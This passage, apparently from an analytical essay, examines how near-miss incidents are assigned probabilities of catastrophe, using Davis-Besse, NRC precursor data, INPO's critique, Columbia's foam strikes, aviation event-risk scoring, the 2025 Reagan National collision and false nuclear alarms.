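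Both sides in such a dispute can still use a shared model to see that the sump and the pumps are irrelevant to their disagreement about corrosion, and how much a different chance of a break would change the result. The model can't establish how fast the steel corroded or how large the cavity was in February 2001. Metallurgists have to estimate those, and in an adversarial case each side hires its own.

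The findings a party wants from its metallurgists also depend on the case. In the arbitration, fast corrosion helped FirstEnergy's case. If a court had instead set damages in proportion to the probability of disaster, the company would have wanted the timeline that gave the lower probability, which might have been the slow one.

### The insurer's safety letter

On 23 February 2007 NEIL's chief executive, David Ripsom, wrote to FirstEnergy about a possible safety problem. *FENOC transmittal of NEIL Letter* (Duncan, 2007) placed his letter on the NRC's public record. He reasoned that if Exponent was right, a reactor head could corrode dangerously between two refuelling shutdowns, and the NRC's inspection rules might be too weak for every plant with similar nozzles. He asked whether FirstEnergy shared Exponent's conclusions. He added that his consultants believed that, if it did, the company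 would have to correct the root-cause report it had given the NRC, which had relied on that report when it allowed the plant to restart.

NEIL insured those other plants, so its concern may have been sincere, but the question was also tactically useful to it in contesting a $200 million claim. FirstEnergy could stand by Exponent, which would reopen the matter with its regulator, or stand by its own 2002 report, which would weaken its expert evidence.

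FirstEnergy told the NRC about the letter the same day, more than two months after it had received Exponent's draft. It handed over the report in March. When the NRC asked how the report fitted with the earlier findings, the company replied on 2 May that Exponent had described the timing more accurately, but admitted that it had not evaluated all of Exponent's assumptions. The NRC noted that FirstEnergy had not tried in its reply to reconcile the two timelines or explain the deposits on the filters and coolers. On 14 May the NRC issued a demand for information, which FirstEnergy had to answer under oath. The NRC could go as far as revoking the company's operating licences, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy accepts blame for Davis-Besse oversight*.

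In the sworn response, dated 13 June, Hagan withdrew much of the company's support for Exponent. He still found its report useful on how the cavity might have grown in its final stages, but he maintained that the leak had been visible before the 2000 shutdown and that staff would have found it if they had cleaned and inspected the head properly. In his own report, Mattson had called Davis-Besse a "superior performing plant" and argued that the whole industry had shared the same misconceptions about boric acid. Hagan rejected the praise and declined to take a position on several of Mattson's other conclusions. He conceded less on wilfulness, pointing out that the NRC had not mentioned it in the formal notice of violation, although it had alleged a pattern of wilful violations in the covering letter. FENOC, the subsidiary that Hagan ran, said in its slides for a meeting with the NRC that the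 damage had not been deliberate.

Cullen and Collins, engineers at the NRC, asked only whether current inspections would catch the cracks even if Exponent's timeline was correct. They found that the inspections would, because by Exponent's own figures a crack needed about 5.1 years to grow before the rapid corrosion began. This was a sensible question for a regulator with other plants to protect, but the answer was of little use to an arbitrator because the engineers never decided which timeline was right.

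An industry panel may have done the claim more harm. FirstEnergy had asked the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, to review Exponent's report, and Duncan (2007) circulated the findings within the NRC in *Results of NEI Review of Exponent Report*. The panel thought Exponent's crack growth rates were near the upper end of the known range but within it. Argonne's recent tests had shown corrosion of up to 7 inches a year, and a 1995 industry guidebook had reported up to 10. The policy required the event to be unforeseeable as well as sudden, and the panel did not consider such rates unpredictable, even if the cavity had formed as fast as Exponent believed.

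The NRC decided not to fine FirstEnergy for the delay in passing on the report, according to Claims Journal (2007). In August it ordered the company to set up a formal review of technical reports written for non-regulatory purposes, so that staff would recognize anything the NRC needed to know (NRC, 2007). FirstEnergy dropped the insurance claim that December, so the arbitrators never ruled on how fast the steel had corroded. A company spokesman said that ending the claim brought "further closure" and did not mention the experts.

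### Penalties for what the company did

By then, FirstEnergy had paid a civil fine of $5.45 million in 2005 and $28 million in 2006 to resolve a criminal case. The Toledo Blade reports that both were records and that both were for withholding information. Hagan instead attributes the civil fine to violations of the plant's programmes for controlling corrosion and correcting faults, and the criminal case to false statements. In an agreement with the Justice Department, FirstEnergy admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC between September and November 2001, while trying to persuade it that the plant was safe to run past the end of the year.

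Neither Hagan nor the Toledo Blade connects either payment to the 6 in 1,000 probability of core damage. The grounds they describe for the payments concern conduct, and making a false statement to a regulator is an offence whatever that probability is. Davis-Besse therefore isn't a precedent for converting a calculated probability into a sum of money, even though it has a published probability and two large payments.

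### Contesting the NRC's own ratings

FirstEnergy's experts wrote hundreds of pages about how the cavity grew once $200 million depended on it. The NRC's final precursor analysis had relied on assumptions about the same growth but included no comments from the company. A precursor result carries no fine, so a plant owner has little reason to pay for a rival calculation. An unchallenged NRC estimate may therefore be less well tested than it appears, and a defendant facing damages would examine it much more closely.

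Licensees have more reason to contest the inspectors' colour ratings, because a poor rating can bring extra inspections. When the NRC proposes a rating worse than green, the licensee can present its own evidence in writing or at a conference with NRC staff before the rating becomes final. It can also appeal the final rating on limited grounds. The licensee may dispute the probability, for example by arguing that a pump would still have run, or argue that it did nothing wrong.

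The second argument succeeded at Sequoyah, where the NRC dropped its preliminary finding over the diesel generator after reviewing the licensee's own evaluation. Hunter explains that the NRC did find a minor violation for inadequate maintenance instructions and practices, but could not directly attribute the generator's failure to them.

That left no final risk evaluation for the precursor programme to adopt, so its analysts did their own. Their results for the two reactors, 10 and 5 in a million, were ten and five times the threshold for a precursor. These results did not depend on whether anyone was to blame, because the generator was equally unavailable either way.

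## Three Mile Island and its forerunners: do the numbers match the accidents?

Analysts can't check the figure of 6 in 1,000 for Davis-Besse on its own, because a single event either damages the core or doesn't. They can check many such figures together. If 100 incidents each had a 0.05 chance of core damage, about five should have ended that way, and a count of zero or thirty would suggest that the figures were wrong.

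Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, put this into a formula. Each possible accident sequence i needs some condition to start it, such as a pipe break or a broken pump, and leads to core damage with probability cᵢ once that condition exists:

expected accidents = Σ P(condition i occurs) × cᵢ ≈ Σ cᵢ over the precursors that did occur

The first sum covers everything that could start an accident, weighted by how likely it is, while the second uses the record of what happened. Dividing the second sum by the number of reactor-years (years of operation added up over all reactors) gives the core damage frequency.

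### Adding up the NRC's table

The NRC's July 2024 list of significant precursors has 57 entries. It leaves out the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island because that event did damage the core.

| Years | Events | Sum of probabilities | Core-damage accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1971 | 8 | 0.044 | 0 |
| 1973–1979 | 33 | 0.959 | 1 |
| 1980–2002 | 16 | 0.061 | 0 |

The first two rows add up to 1.003 expected accidents, and one occurred. This match is only weak evidence that the probabilities are right. When the expected number of accidents is 1, the chance of getting exactly one is 37 percent, and the chance of getting none is the same. If the true probabilities were a tenth of those in the table, there would still have been a 10 percent chance of at least one accident. If they were four times those in the table, there would have been a 9 percent chance of at most one. The later years are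 even less informative. With 0.061 accidents expected, the chance of none is 94 percent, and it would still be 54 percent if the true probabilities were ten times as high.

Two events make up most of the total. The NRC assigns 0.4 to the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry and 0.3 to a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco, which leaves 0.303 for the other 39 events up to 1979. The analysts began work in June 1979, less than three months after Three Mile Island, so they already knew how every event before then had ended and that there had been one accident.

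Before its core was damaged, Three Mile Island was a precursor like the others, so its probability of core damage at that stage also belongs in the sum. Nobody has a firm value for it, and the total for 1969 to 1979 could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.0. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the same circumstances would not have led to core damage every time, so giving the event a probability of 1 overcounts it.

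The NRC also has doubts about its early figures. The simplified calculations it used until 1992 may have overestimated the risk from some events. But its early screening usually excluded equipment failures that left a backup working, so it probably missed some precursors in the 1970s and 1980s.

### The 1982 study and the industry's reply

Most of the early figures closely follow those in the programme's first large study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (NUREG/CR-2497). Minarick and Kukielka (1982) wrote it for Oak Ridge National Laboratory as employees of a contractor, Science Applications. They screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, 52 of which they considered significant.

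The analysts used the same reports to estimate how often plants lost grid power or feedwater and how often safety functions failed when needed. They put these rates into standard event trees, which they adapted to each plant as far as they could. They assumed a crew would fix a failure nine times in ten if it could easily be fixed from the control room, and one time in two if someone had to go to the equipment.

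The result was a core damage frequency between 1.7 and 4.5 in 1,000 per reactor-year, well above the predictions of risk models such as WASH-1400. The upper figure can be reconstructed from the probabilities of the 52 significant events, which add up to 1.94. Three Mile Island contributes 1 to that sum because it is counted as certain. Dividing 1.94 by the 432 reactor-years in the period gives 0.0045.

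In the preface, the director of the Oak Ridge centre that produced the study conceded that the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. He asked whether anyone could say, given conditions in early 1979, if an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected every 4 years or every 100.

The nuclear industry thought the figure was much too high. Its safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), reviewed the 52 events and published its own probabilities in September 1982. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) compares the two sets of figures. For the 47 events other than Three Mile Island that INPO re-rated, its upper limits add up to about 0.03, while the original study's figures add up to 0.93. INPO's figure was higher than the study's for only one event, which accounts for a third of INPO's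 total.

Browns Ferry accounts for much of the gap. On 22 March 1975 an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the cables, and one of the reactors lost all its emergency cooling systems. The crew opened relief valves to lower the pressure so that an ordinary low-pressure pump could supply water. At about 6 p.m. they lost control of the valves and the pressure rose again. For more than three hours, only a small pump meant for the control rods was still getting water into the reactor, but the fuel stayed covered throughout the incident.

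INPO used a similar event tree to the study's but different probabilities:

| What fails | 1982 study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure cooling | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure cooling | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The core is damaged if high-pressure cooling fails and the crew then either can't lower the pressure or has no low-pressure cooling:

Study: 1.0 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.325

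INPO: 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01) = 0.0035

The study's published figure is 0.39. The difference appears to come from the tree's last branch, which covers long-term cooling. INPO's estimate is about a hundred times lower than either figure.

The high-pressure branch matters most, and there the study and INPO disagree about whether to count measures the crew never took. The control rod pump was delivering about 100 gallons a minute. Basin and colleagues cite a calculation that 218 gallons a minute, starting 40 minutes after shutdown, would have kept the core covered without lowering the pressure. Opening one valve would have raised the pump's output to about 225 gallons a minute, and the crew could also have connected the other reactor's pump. The study did not count such options, while INPO assumed that high-pressure cooling would have failed only one time in twenty.

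The study's value of 1.0 is hard to defend, because one pump was partly performing the function the whole time. But INPO's 0.05 is reasonable only if a crew without many of its controls and instruments would almost always have found a way to increase the flow. The crew's failure to use these options doesn't show which value is closer to the truth, since people may try harder when they have no other options left.

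The gap is even wider for Rancho Seco. Instruments lost power, the main feedwater stopped, and a false reading led the operators to believe that a steam generator still had enough water. They were slow to open the valves for the emergency supply, and the generator boiled dry. The study gave this event 0.25. INPO's limit was below 0.0004, about 700 times lower.

INPO also put the general failure rate of emergency feedwater systems at about a fifth of the study's estimate. It objected that the study had counted partial failures, and failures found while testing equipment after maintenance, as complete losses. According to Basin and colleagues, the estimated reliability of these systems varied by up to a factor of a hundred between plants, so any single rate would be badly wrong for some of them. They thought a systematic bias in each group's judgement explained much of the disagreement.

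Basin and his co-reviewers worked for Science Applications, which had done much of the study, but they still concluded that its figures were good enough for ranking events but not for estimating the actual chance of core damage. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, the volume for 1980 and 1981, Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984) report that industry reviewers mostly criticized the standard trees for overlooking features of particular plants. Other reviewers complained that the study gave no range of uncertainty.

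The accident record gives some support to the study over INPO. If INPO's 0.03 were right, the chance of at least one accident would have been about 3 percent. But neither sum includes the chance of core damage at Three Mile Island as it stood before the damage occurred. If that chance was high, INPO's other figures would be much easier to reconcile with the record.

### The valve that stuck first at Davis-Besse

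A good match between totals can also hide errors in single entries. On 24 September 1977 a false signal at Davis-Besse closed a feedwater valve, and the water level in one steam generator fell. A relief valve on the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water, opened nine times and then stuck open. The NRC rates the event at 1 in 1,000, the lowest value that qualifies for its list. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted.

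Both crews saw the water level in the pressurizer rise and thought the reactor had plenty of water, when it was losing water through the open valve. So they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the loss. The Davis-Besse crew realized after about 20 minutes that the valve was open, and closed another valve behind it. The Three Mile Island crew took more than two hours to do the same.

Some of the difference in outcome came from the condition of the plants rather than the actions of the crews. Davis-Besse was running at about a tenth of full power, so its fuel gave off much less heat after the shutdown. Three Mile Island had been running close to full power, and closed valves cut off its emergency feedwater for the first few minutes.

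Even so, 1 in 1,000 looks low for an event in which the crew had already made the error that would later destroy a reactor. The standard trees of 1982 had branches for whether the relief valve closed and whether the emergency pumps worked, but none for a crew switching off working pumps. The study based its failure rates largely on equipment failures in tests, which are little help in predicting how a crew will interpret a misleading gauge.

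The method's central rule, which assigns whatever worked its ordinary chance of failing, doesn't solve this problem. To apply the rule to Davis-Besse, an analyst has to know how often a crew that has misread the pressurizer will fail to notice the mistake in time, and no statistics existed for that. The error did no damage in 1977, so an analyst could easily have seen only that the crew recovered.

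Operators can also learn from an accident, which changes the probability again. In February 1980, eleven months after Three Mile Island, a short circuit at Crystal River disabled or distorted about 70 percent of one set of instruments, and the relief valve opened and stayed open. This time the operator decided he didn't have enough information to justify stopping the emergency pumps, so they kept running, and about 43,000 gallons of water spilled into the containment building. The NRC rates this event at 5 in 1,000, five times as high as Davis-Besse in 1977, although the crew made the safer choice. The lost instruments and a steam generator that boiled dry presumably account for some of the higher rating.

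The early trees may have been least reliable for the most unusual events. In the volume of *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* for 1986, Minarick, Harris and colleagues found that the more serious events of 1984 to 1986 were closer to what risk models usually contain than those of 1969 to 1981. But Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models still did not capture 30 percent of US precursors between 2000 and 2010.

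### Why adding the probabilities can count a failure twice

The sum can be wrong even when every probability in it is right. In the invented plant with a pump and a second water supply, 1,000 pipe breaks lead to core damage 5 times on average. A precursor analyst gives 0.005 to each of the 900 breaks in which the pump worked, and 0.05 to each of the 100 in which it failed:

900 × 0.005 + 100 × 0.05 = 4.5 + 5 = 9.5

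This is almost twice the true number. The analyst has counted the pump's failures twice, once when they happened and again as a possibility in the breaks where the pump worked. If the analyst also gives the 5 accidents a probability of 1 instead of 0.05, as the 1982 study did with Three Mile Island, the sum rises to 14.25. INPO likewise criticized the study for adding real failures to the probabilities of failures that had not occurred.

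A threshold removes much of the error. If the analyst ignores the 900 breaks in which the pump worked, the sum is 5 again. The NRC has excluded routine shutdowns since 1988, but its list still contains old events in which the main backup worked. When Haddam Neck lost grid power in 1969, for example, all three emergency generators started, yet the event has a probability of 2 in 1,000. The total of 1.003 is therefore probably somewhat inflated.

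Critics can also object that Minarick and Kukielka tested their model on data they had used to build it. They calculated the failure rate of emergency feedwater from eight events, including Rancho Seco and Three Mile Island, and counted Three Mile Island as half a failure. They then used that rate to judge how close other plants had come to an accident. A cleaner test would apply failure rates from one period to events in another, but with no US accidents since 1979, it would have little power to detect an error.

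The third objection is that plants change. After clogged strainers starved the emergency feedwater pumps at Point Beach in 1974, the plant removed the strainers, so that failure could not recur there. A rate that counts that failure is too high for Point Beach after the repair. But the same fault appeared at Kewaunee in November 1975, so a repair at one plant did not protect the rest. Basin and colleagues accepted the study's frequency as an indicator of past performance but rejected it as a forecast. Judging how dangerous a past event was doesn't require a forecast, so later repairs are irrelevant to that judgment.

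### Bayesian replies

A Bayesian analyst can avoid the double counting by estimating each branch of the tree instead of adding up incidents. The analyst starts with a range of plausible values for each branch and narrows it as evidence comes in, using each observation once. In the invented plant, the 1,000 breaks are evidence about the pump, which failed in 100 of them. Those 100 failures are evidence about the operators, who failed in 5 of them. Multiplying the 1,000 breaks by the two failure rates gives the correct total of 5 accidents.

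Near-misses are still useful in this approach because later barriers are tested in practice only after earlier ones have failed. The analyst can also give less weight to failures that happened before a repair. To reconcile the study with INPO, Basin and colleagues pointed to a 1979 paper by Apostolakis and Mosleh on combining expert opinion with statistical evidence about core melts. But when there is little evidence, the answer still depends heavily on the starting range, and the two groups would probably have chosen very different ranges.

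The same reasoning shows roughly how much the accident record should change someone's mind. Suppose they think it equally likely that the NRC's figures are right on average or that they are ten times too high. The chance of exactly one accident between 1969 and 1979 is 37 percent if the figures are right and 9 percent if they are ten times too high, so the odds shift to about 4 to 1 in favour of the NRC. The years from 1980 to 2002 barely change this, because an accident in that period was unlikely either way. That leaves about a one in five chance that the figures are ten times too high, even before allowing for double counting.

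Wheatley and colleagues count five core-damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If the core damage frequency were 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, we would expect only 0.15 accidents. Even if Fukushima counts as one accident, because a single tsunami caused all three, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 1 in 2,000. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000, that chance would be 19 percent. Their estimate from US precursors since 1980 is also around 1 in 10,000. This agreement is encouraging, although the worldwide record includes very different reactors and older periods. These are averages over hundreds of plants, and they could be right even if many of the individual ratings were badly wrong.

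## Shuttle foam strikes and near-collisions over Washington: rating a near-miss without a full model

When the NRC's analysts and their critics disagree, they are at least arguing about a model of the plant, which either side can alter to fit the incident. Most industries have no such model, so their investigators usually rate a near-miss by judgement or by the share of similar events that ended in disaster.

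### Foam strikes that did no harm

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia and hit the front edge of its left wing. Columbia stayed in orbit for 16 days. During its return on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their heat-resistant tiles. Technicians repaired the tiles between flights, and managers gradually began to treat foam as a maintenance problem.

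The piece that hit Columbia came from a foam ramp near the struts joining the tank to the shuttle. The board identified six earlier flights on which that ramp had lost foam. On the latest of them, in October 2002, the foam dented part of a booster rocket. Managers asked for a study of the cause, but two more shuttles, the second of them Columbia, took off before anyone had finished it.

Six harmless foam losses are weak evidence of safety. If each one had a 1 in 7 chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of surviving all six would still be (6/7)⁶, or 40 percent. Even a 39 percent chance of disaster per loss would leave a 5 percent chance of surviving all six.

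*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers fail to learn from near-misses because they regard them as successes and so feel safer. The paper distinguishes the risk people feel from the risk that statistics support, and a lucky escape can lower the felt risk without changing the statistical risk.

In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same failure data, but only one group also read about earlier near-misses. As they later described the task in the Harvard Business Review, participants were driving a rover on Mars and faced an almost certain severe sandstorm, which would have a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. About three-quarters of those who knew the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive on, compared with 13 percent of the others. Participants who doubted the 40 percent figure could reasonably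 have treated the rover's record as evidence against it, so the gap may not be entirely due to error, but it is still very large given that the record was only a few lucky escapes.

People's response to a near-miss also depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines near-misses involving hurricanes and oil rigs in the path of a storm. People who see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks. If the incident draws attention to the harm it almost caused, they are more likely to take precautions. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that related studies found the same complacency in professional risk experts, so expertise is not a reliable protection.

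### How NASA's handbook grades an anomaly

NASA (2011) published its *Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook* eight years after the loss of Columbia. NASA's analysts start from anomalies, which are recorded departures from a system's expected behavior, and evaluate what each means for the safety of the whole system. They then use calculation and discussion to consider what the anomaly could do in other circumstances, so they can identify the anomalies that could lead to something worse if nobody corrects the cause.

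Analysts can grade the anomalies with a tool for structured deliberation and an Anomalous Condition Risk Index, both of which NASA describes in appendices. Another appendix covers how to define a basis for trends, which matters for a recurring fault like foam loss.

Projection was the step most needed in analyzing the foam strikes. In October 2002, foam hit a booster and left only a dent. An analyst projecting that strike to other circumstances would have asked where the same piece could have gone if it had come off a moment later or tumbled differently, and the wing was an obvious answer. Projection follows the same reasoning as the central rule of precursor analysis, because it doesn't count the foam's lucky path as a protection.

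The analyst would still have needed to know what foam could do to a wing, and many engineers doubted that something so light could break the hard panels along the wing's front edge. In July 2003 investigators fired a block of foam weighing about 1.7 pounds at one of these panels and made a hole about 16 inches across. Without such a test, analysts could easily have given foam strikes a low grade, even after a well-organized discussion.

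NASA did have risk models. *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems*, by Groen, Stamatelatos and colleagues, describes precursor analysis as a way to connect those models, which often rely on historical or generic failure statistics, with the anomalies that show how a particular system is actually failing. A model built from generic statistics may not include foam strikes at all, so grading a strike is partly a way to find out what the model omits.

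### Two questions about an aviation incident

Airlines receive far more incident reports than they can investigate fully. The Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) working group therefore developed a quick way to score them, called event risk classification (ERC). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, explains the method in *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024).

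The rater answers two questions. If the event had escalated into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been? And how effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that accident? The answers select a cell in a matrix, which in the working group's standard version has these values:

| Most credible outcome | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
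|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accident | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major accident | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rater considers the most credible accident, which may be less severe than the worst one imaginable, and ignores how often such events happen. ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* makes clear that only the remaining barriers count, so the second answer is a rough verbal version of c, the conditional probability of catastrophe.

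A near-collision at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport illustrates the scoring. The Air Current describes a regional jet approaching Runway 33 while a military helicopter flew a route along the Potomac River that crossed the jet's path. The controller had told the helicopter's pilot to keep the jet in sight and stay clear of it, an arrangement called visual separation. The gap shrank to less than 1,000 feet with both aircraft at the same altitude. The controller repeatedly asked whether the helicopter's pilot could see the jet, then told the pilot to pass behind it. Moments later the jet aborted its landing.

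On the first question, the credible accident was clearly a collision between an airliner and a helicopter, which puts the event in the top row.

For the second answer, the rater checks each barrier. Visual separation had largely failed, since the helicopter was supposed to stay well clear and had not. The jet's collision-avoidance system may not have helped much either, because such systems don't tell pilots to climb or descend during a descent below 900 feet. The remaining barriers were the controller's late instructions and the jet crew's decision to abort. Both may have helped, but the rater has to judge how reliably they would work another time. "Minimal" seems a fair description of their effectiveness, which gives a score of 500.

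Another rater could reasonably choose "limited", for a score of 102, because the controller was watching and aborting a landing is a routine manoeuvre. A third might think that only luck kept the aircraft apart and give 2,500. The highest score is about 25 times the lowest, even though all three raters agree on the facts and on the possible accident.

ICAO's *ARMS-Event Risk Classification* (2022) describes the scores as relative values, which is a safer way to read them because they aren't probabilities. If "not effective" meant an accident was certain, the top row would imply a 20 percent chance of an accident (500/2,500) with "minimal" barriers and a 2 percent chance with "effective" ones. Few airlines would call a barrier effective if it failed to prevent one catastrophe in 50. At a reactor, 2 percent would be twenty times the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor.

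This also limits the use of total scores. ICAO recommends adding up the scores of many events to track an airline's risk over time. Fifty events with a score of 50 each have the same total as one event with a score of 2,500, but nothing in the method shows that the fifty together carried the same risk as the one. A rising total may still be a useful warning if the airline scores its events consistently.

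*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) made a related scheme part of the European Union's law on aviation reporting. According to EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*, the rater determines a severity and a probability, then finds the risk score in a matrix. To determine severity, the rater identifies the most likely type of accident the event could have escalated to, then a category of potential loss of life that depends partly on the size of the aircraft. If the jet in the near-collision had been larger, the severity could have been higher even though a collision was no more likely. A court that wanted only c would have to separate probability from severity again.

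Both schemes depend on the rater knowing what accident was possible. Before 2003, an engineer who believed that foam could only chip tiles would have put a foam strike in the row for minor damage, where the highest ARMS score is 100. An engineer who rated the barriers the same way but knew that foam could break the wing would have given the strike a score 25 times as high.

### From close approaches to a collision

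On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet on its approach to Runway 33 at Reagan National, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. A year later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, adopted its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The report found that a helicopter flying at 200 feet along the river's east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to that runway. The margin was even smaller farther from the bank.

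After a near-collision in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or closing that part of the helicopter route, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not adopt the proposal. The NTSB's probable causes included the placement of the route, the FAA's failure to act on such recommendations, and an overreliance on visual separation.

The investigation also produced something that most near-miss cases lack, which is a large count of earlier close approaches. Dividing one collision by each count gives a crude estimate of how likely a close approach was to end in a collision:

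| Period | What counts as close | Close approaches | Collisions per close approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | Under 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 0.007% |
| Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | Within 1,000 feet | 4,067 | 0.02% |
| Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | Within 500 feet | 348 | 0.3% |
| Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | Under 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 | 0.5% |
| Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | Under 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 1.2% |

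The highest estimate is 179 times the lowest, although the collision is the same one throughout.

The counts have gaps and inconsistencies, but these matter little beside a factor of 179. The counts ending in December 2024 cover commercial flights and stop a month before the collision, though another month at the usual rate would add less than 3 percent. The counts starting in 2018 cover only helicopters on two of the routes, and the monthly averages printed with them imply 62 months of data, although the stated period is 86 months. The NTSB gives the 85 closest events as 0.004 percent of 944,179 flight operations, but the correct figure is 0.009 percent.

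Every row may be roughly right as an average for its own group. The rows conflict only when someone has to choose one for a particular incident. On 1 May 2025, an Army helicopter bound for the Pentagon came within 0.4 miles horizontally and 200 feet vertically of a Republic Airways flight, according to FOX 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*. At that distance, the event meets only the widest definition, which puts its chance of ending in a collision at 0.007 percent. But an aviation expert told the station that people were lucky the controller noticed the helicopter's unexpected climb at the last moment and sent the airliner around. If he is right, the event was much more dangerous than the average one in its group.

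Distance is a poor guide to danger because it records how the encounter ended. Two aircraft can pass 900 feet apart in daylight, with each crew watching the other, and be in little danger, while two others can pass half a mile apart at night, with nobody looking, and miss through luck. The radar counts mix these cases because they don't show whether the pilots were using visual separation. An analyst following the precursor method would group encounters by which barriers had failed and treat the final distance as partly luck, as the NRC did with the size of the cavity at Davis-Besse.

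The estimates also rest on a single collision. The day before it happened, the same division would have given zero in every row that covers 2021 to 2024. An analyst could then have said only, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of a collision per encounter was below about 3.5 percent for the 85 closest events. With the collision counted, the 95 percent range for those events is still wide, from about 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 15, even assuming the period was not chosen because a collision followed it.

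Without a collision to count, an analyst might extrapolate from how quickly the number of encounters falls with distance. Halving the distance from 1,000 feet to 500 cut the number by a factor of 11.7. If the same factor held for three more halvings, there would have been about 0.2 encounters within roughly 60 feet, close enough for aircraft of this size to touch. If the aircraft had passed each other at random, each halving would divide the count by about four, which gives five such encounters. Both estimates are within a factor of about five of the real number, which was one, but the extrapolation depends on how well pilots and controllers keep aircraft apart at distances for which there is almost no data.

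Counting commands from cockpit collision-avoidance systems would have understated the risk near Reagan National. These systems suppress commands to climb or descend close to the ground, which is where the helicopter route crossed the approach. They issued 13.9 such commands per 10,000 flights near the airport, well below the national average of 21.7.

### A rank or a probability

| Method | What it needs | Would two raters agree? | Output |
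|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's grading of anomalies | Anomaly records and engineers who know the system | Perhaps after discussion | A grade and a risk index |
| ARMS and the European scheme | A list of barriers and raters who know the operation | Often on the accident, less often on the barriers | A relative score |
| Counting close approaches | Many recorded events, one definition and at least one accident | Yes, once they share a definition | An average probability for a group |

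ICAO considers the ARMS method far less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix, because the rater doesn't have to guess how often an event will occur. That is plausible, but ICAO cites no test of how often two raters give the same score. ICAO also notes that nobody has reviewed the method since 2010 and that ARMS did not design it for other industries. Users in another industry would first have to work out which barriers matter in their field.

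The FAA's experience suggests that agreement would be hard to reach. An automated system flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around Reagan National between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. One FAA safety manager acknowledged that reviewers may differ in "their perception of what is the possibility of collision". The reviewers also focused on whether anyone had broken a rule rather than on the risk of a collision.

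Counting removes much of this disagreement, but people can still disagree about what to count. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the NTSB's board that early and later estimates of close encounters had conflicted and that no standard definition existed. The NTSB recommended that the FAA create one, along with a public database of encounters. If the FAA sets the definition before the next accident, neither side in a lawsuit will be able to choose one that favors its case.

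Only counting produces a probability, and only for a group of events. To get one for a single near-miss, an analyst could use the barriers from an ARMS rating as the branches of an event tree and look for a failure rate for each. The NTSB's data provide some of these rates. When aircraft were landing towards the north, about 7 percent used Runway 33. Of the 523 helicopter flights that used the relevant part of the route over 13 months, 49 percent exceeded its altitude limit at least once. The analyst would still need to know how often a helicopter crew told to keep an airliner in sight at night loses track of it or watches the wrong lights.

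## False alarms of nuclear attack: estimates for a catastrophe that has never happened

Warning systems have reported missiles that did not exist, but no government has launched nuclear weapons in response. An analyst estimating c, the conditional probability of catastrophe, for such a false alarm therefore has no disasters to count, whereas the collision estimates for Reagan National rest on one collision. The analyst also can't check the estimate against a real accident, even as weakly as Three Mile Island allows for reactors.

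### Alarms that stopped short

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training tape had fed an exercise into the live warning system. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip filled the displays with missile counts that kept changing. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

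According to Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*, early warning systems reported a Russian missile launch with "99.9% certainty" in 1960, when the moon was rising. In 1995, Russian operators thought a Norwegian scientific rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached Russia's leaders, who decided not to respond.

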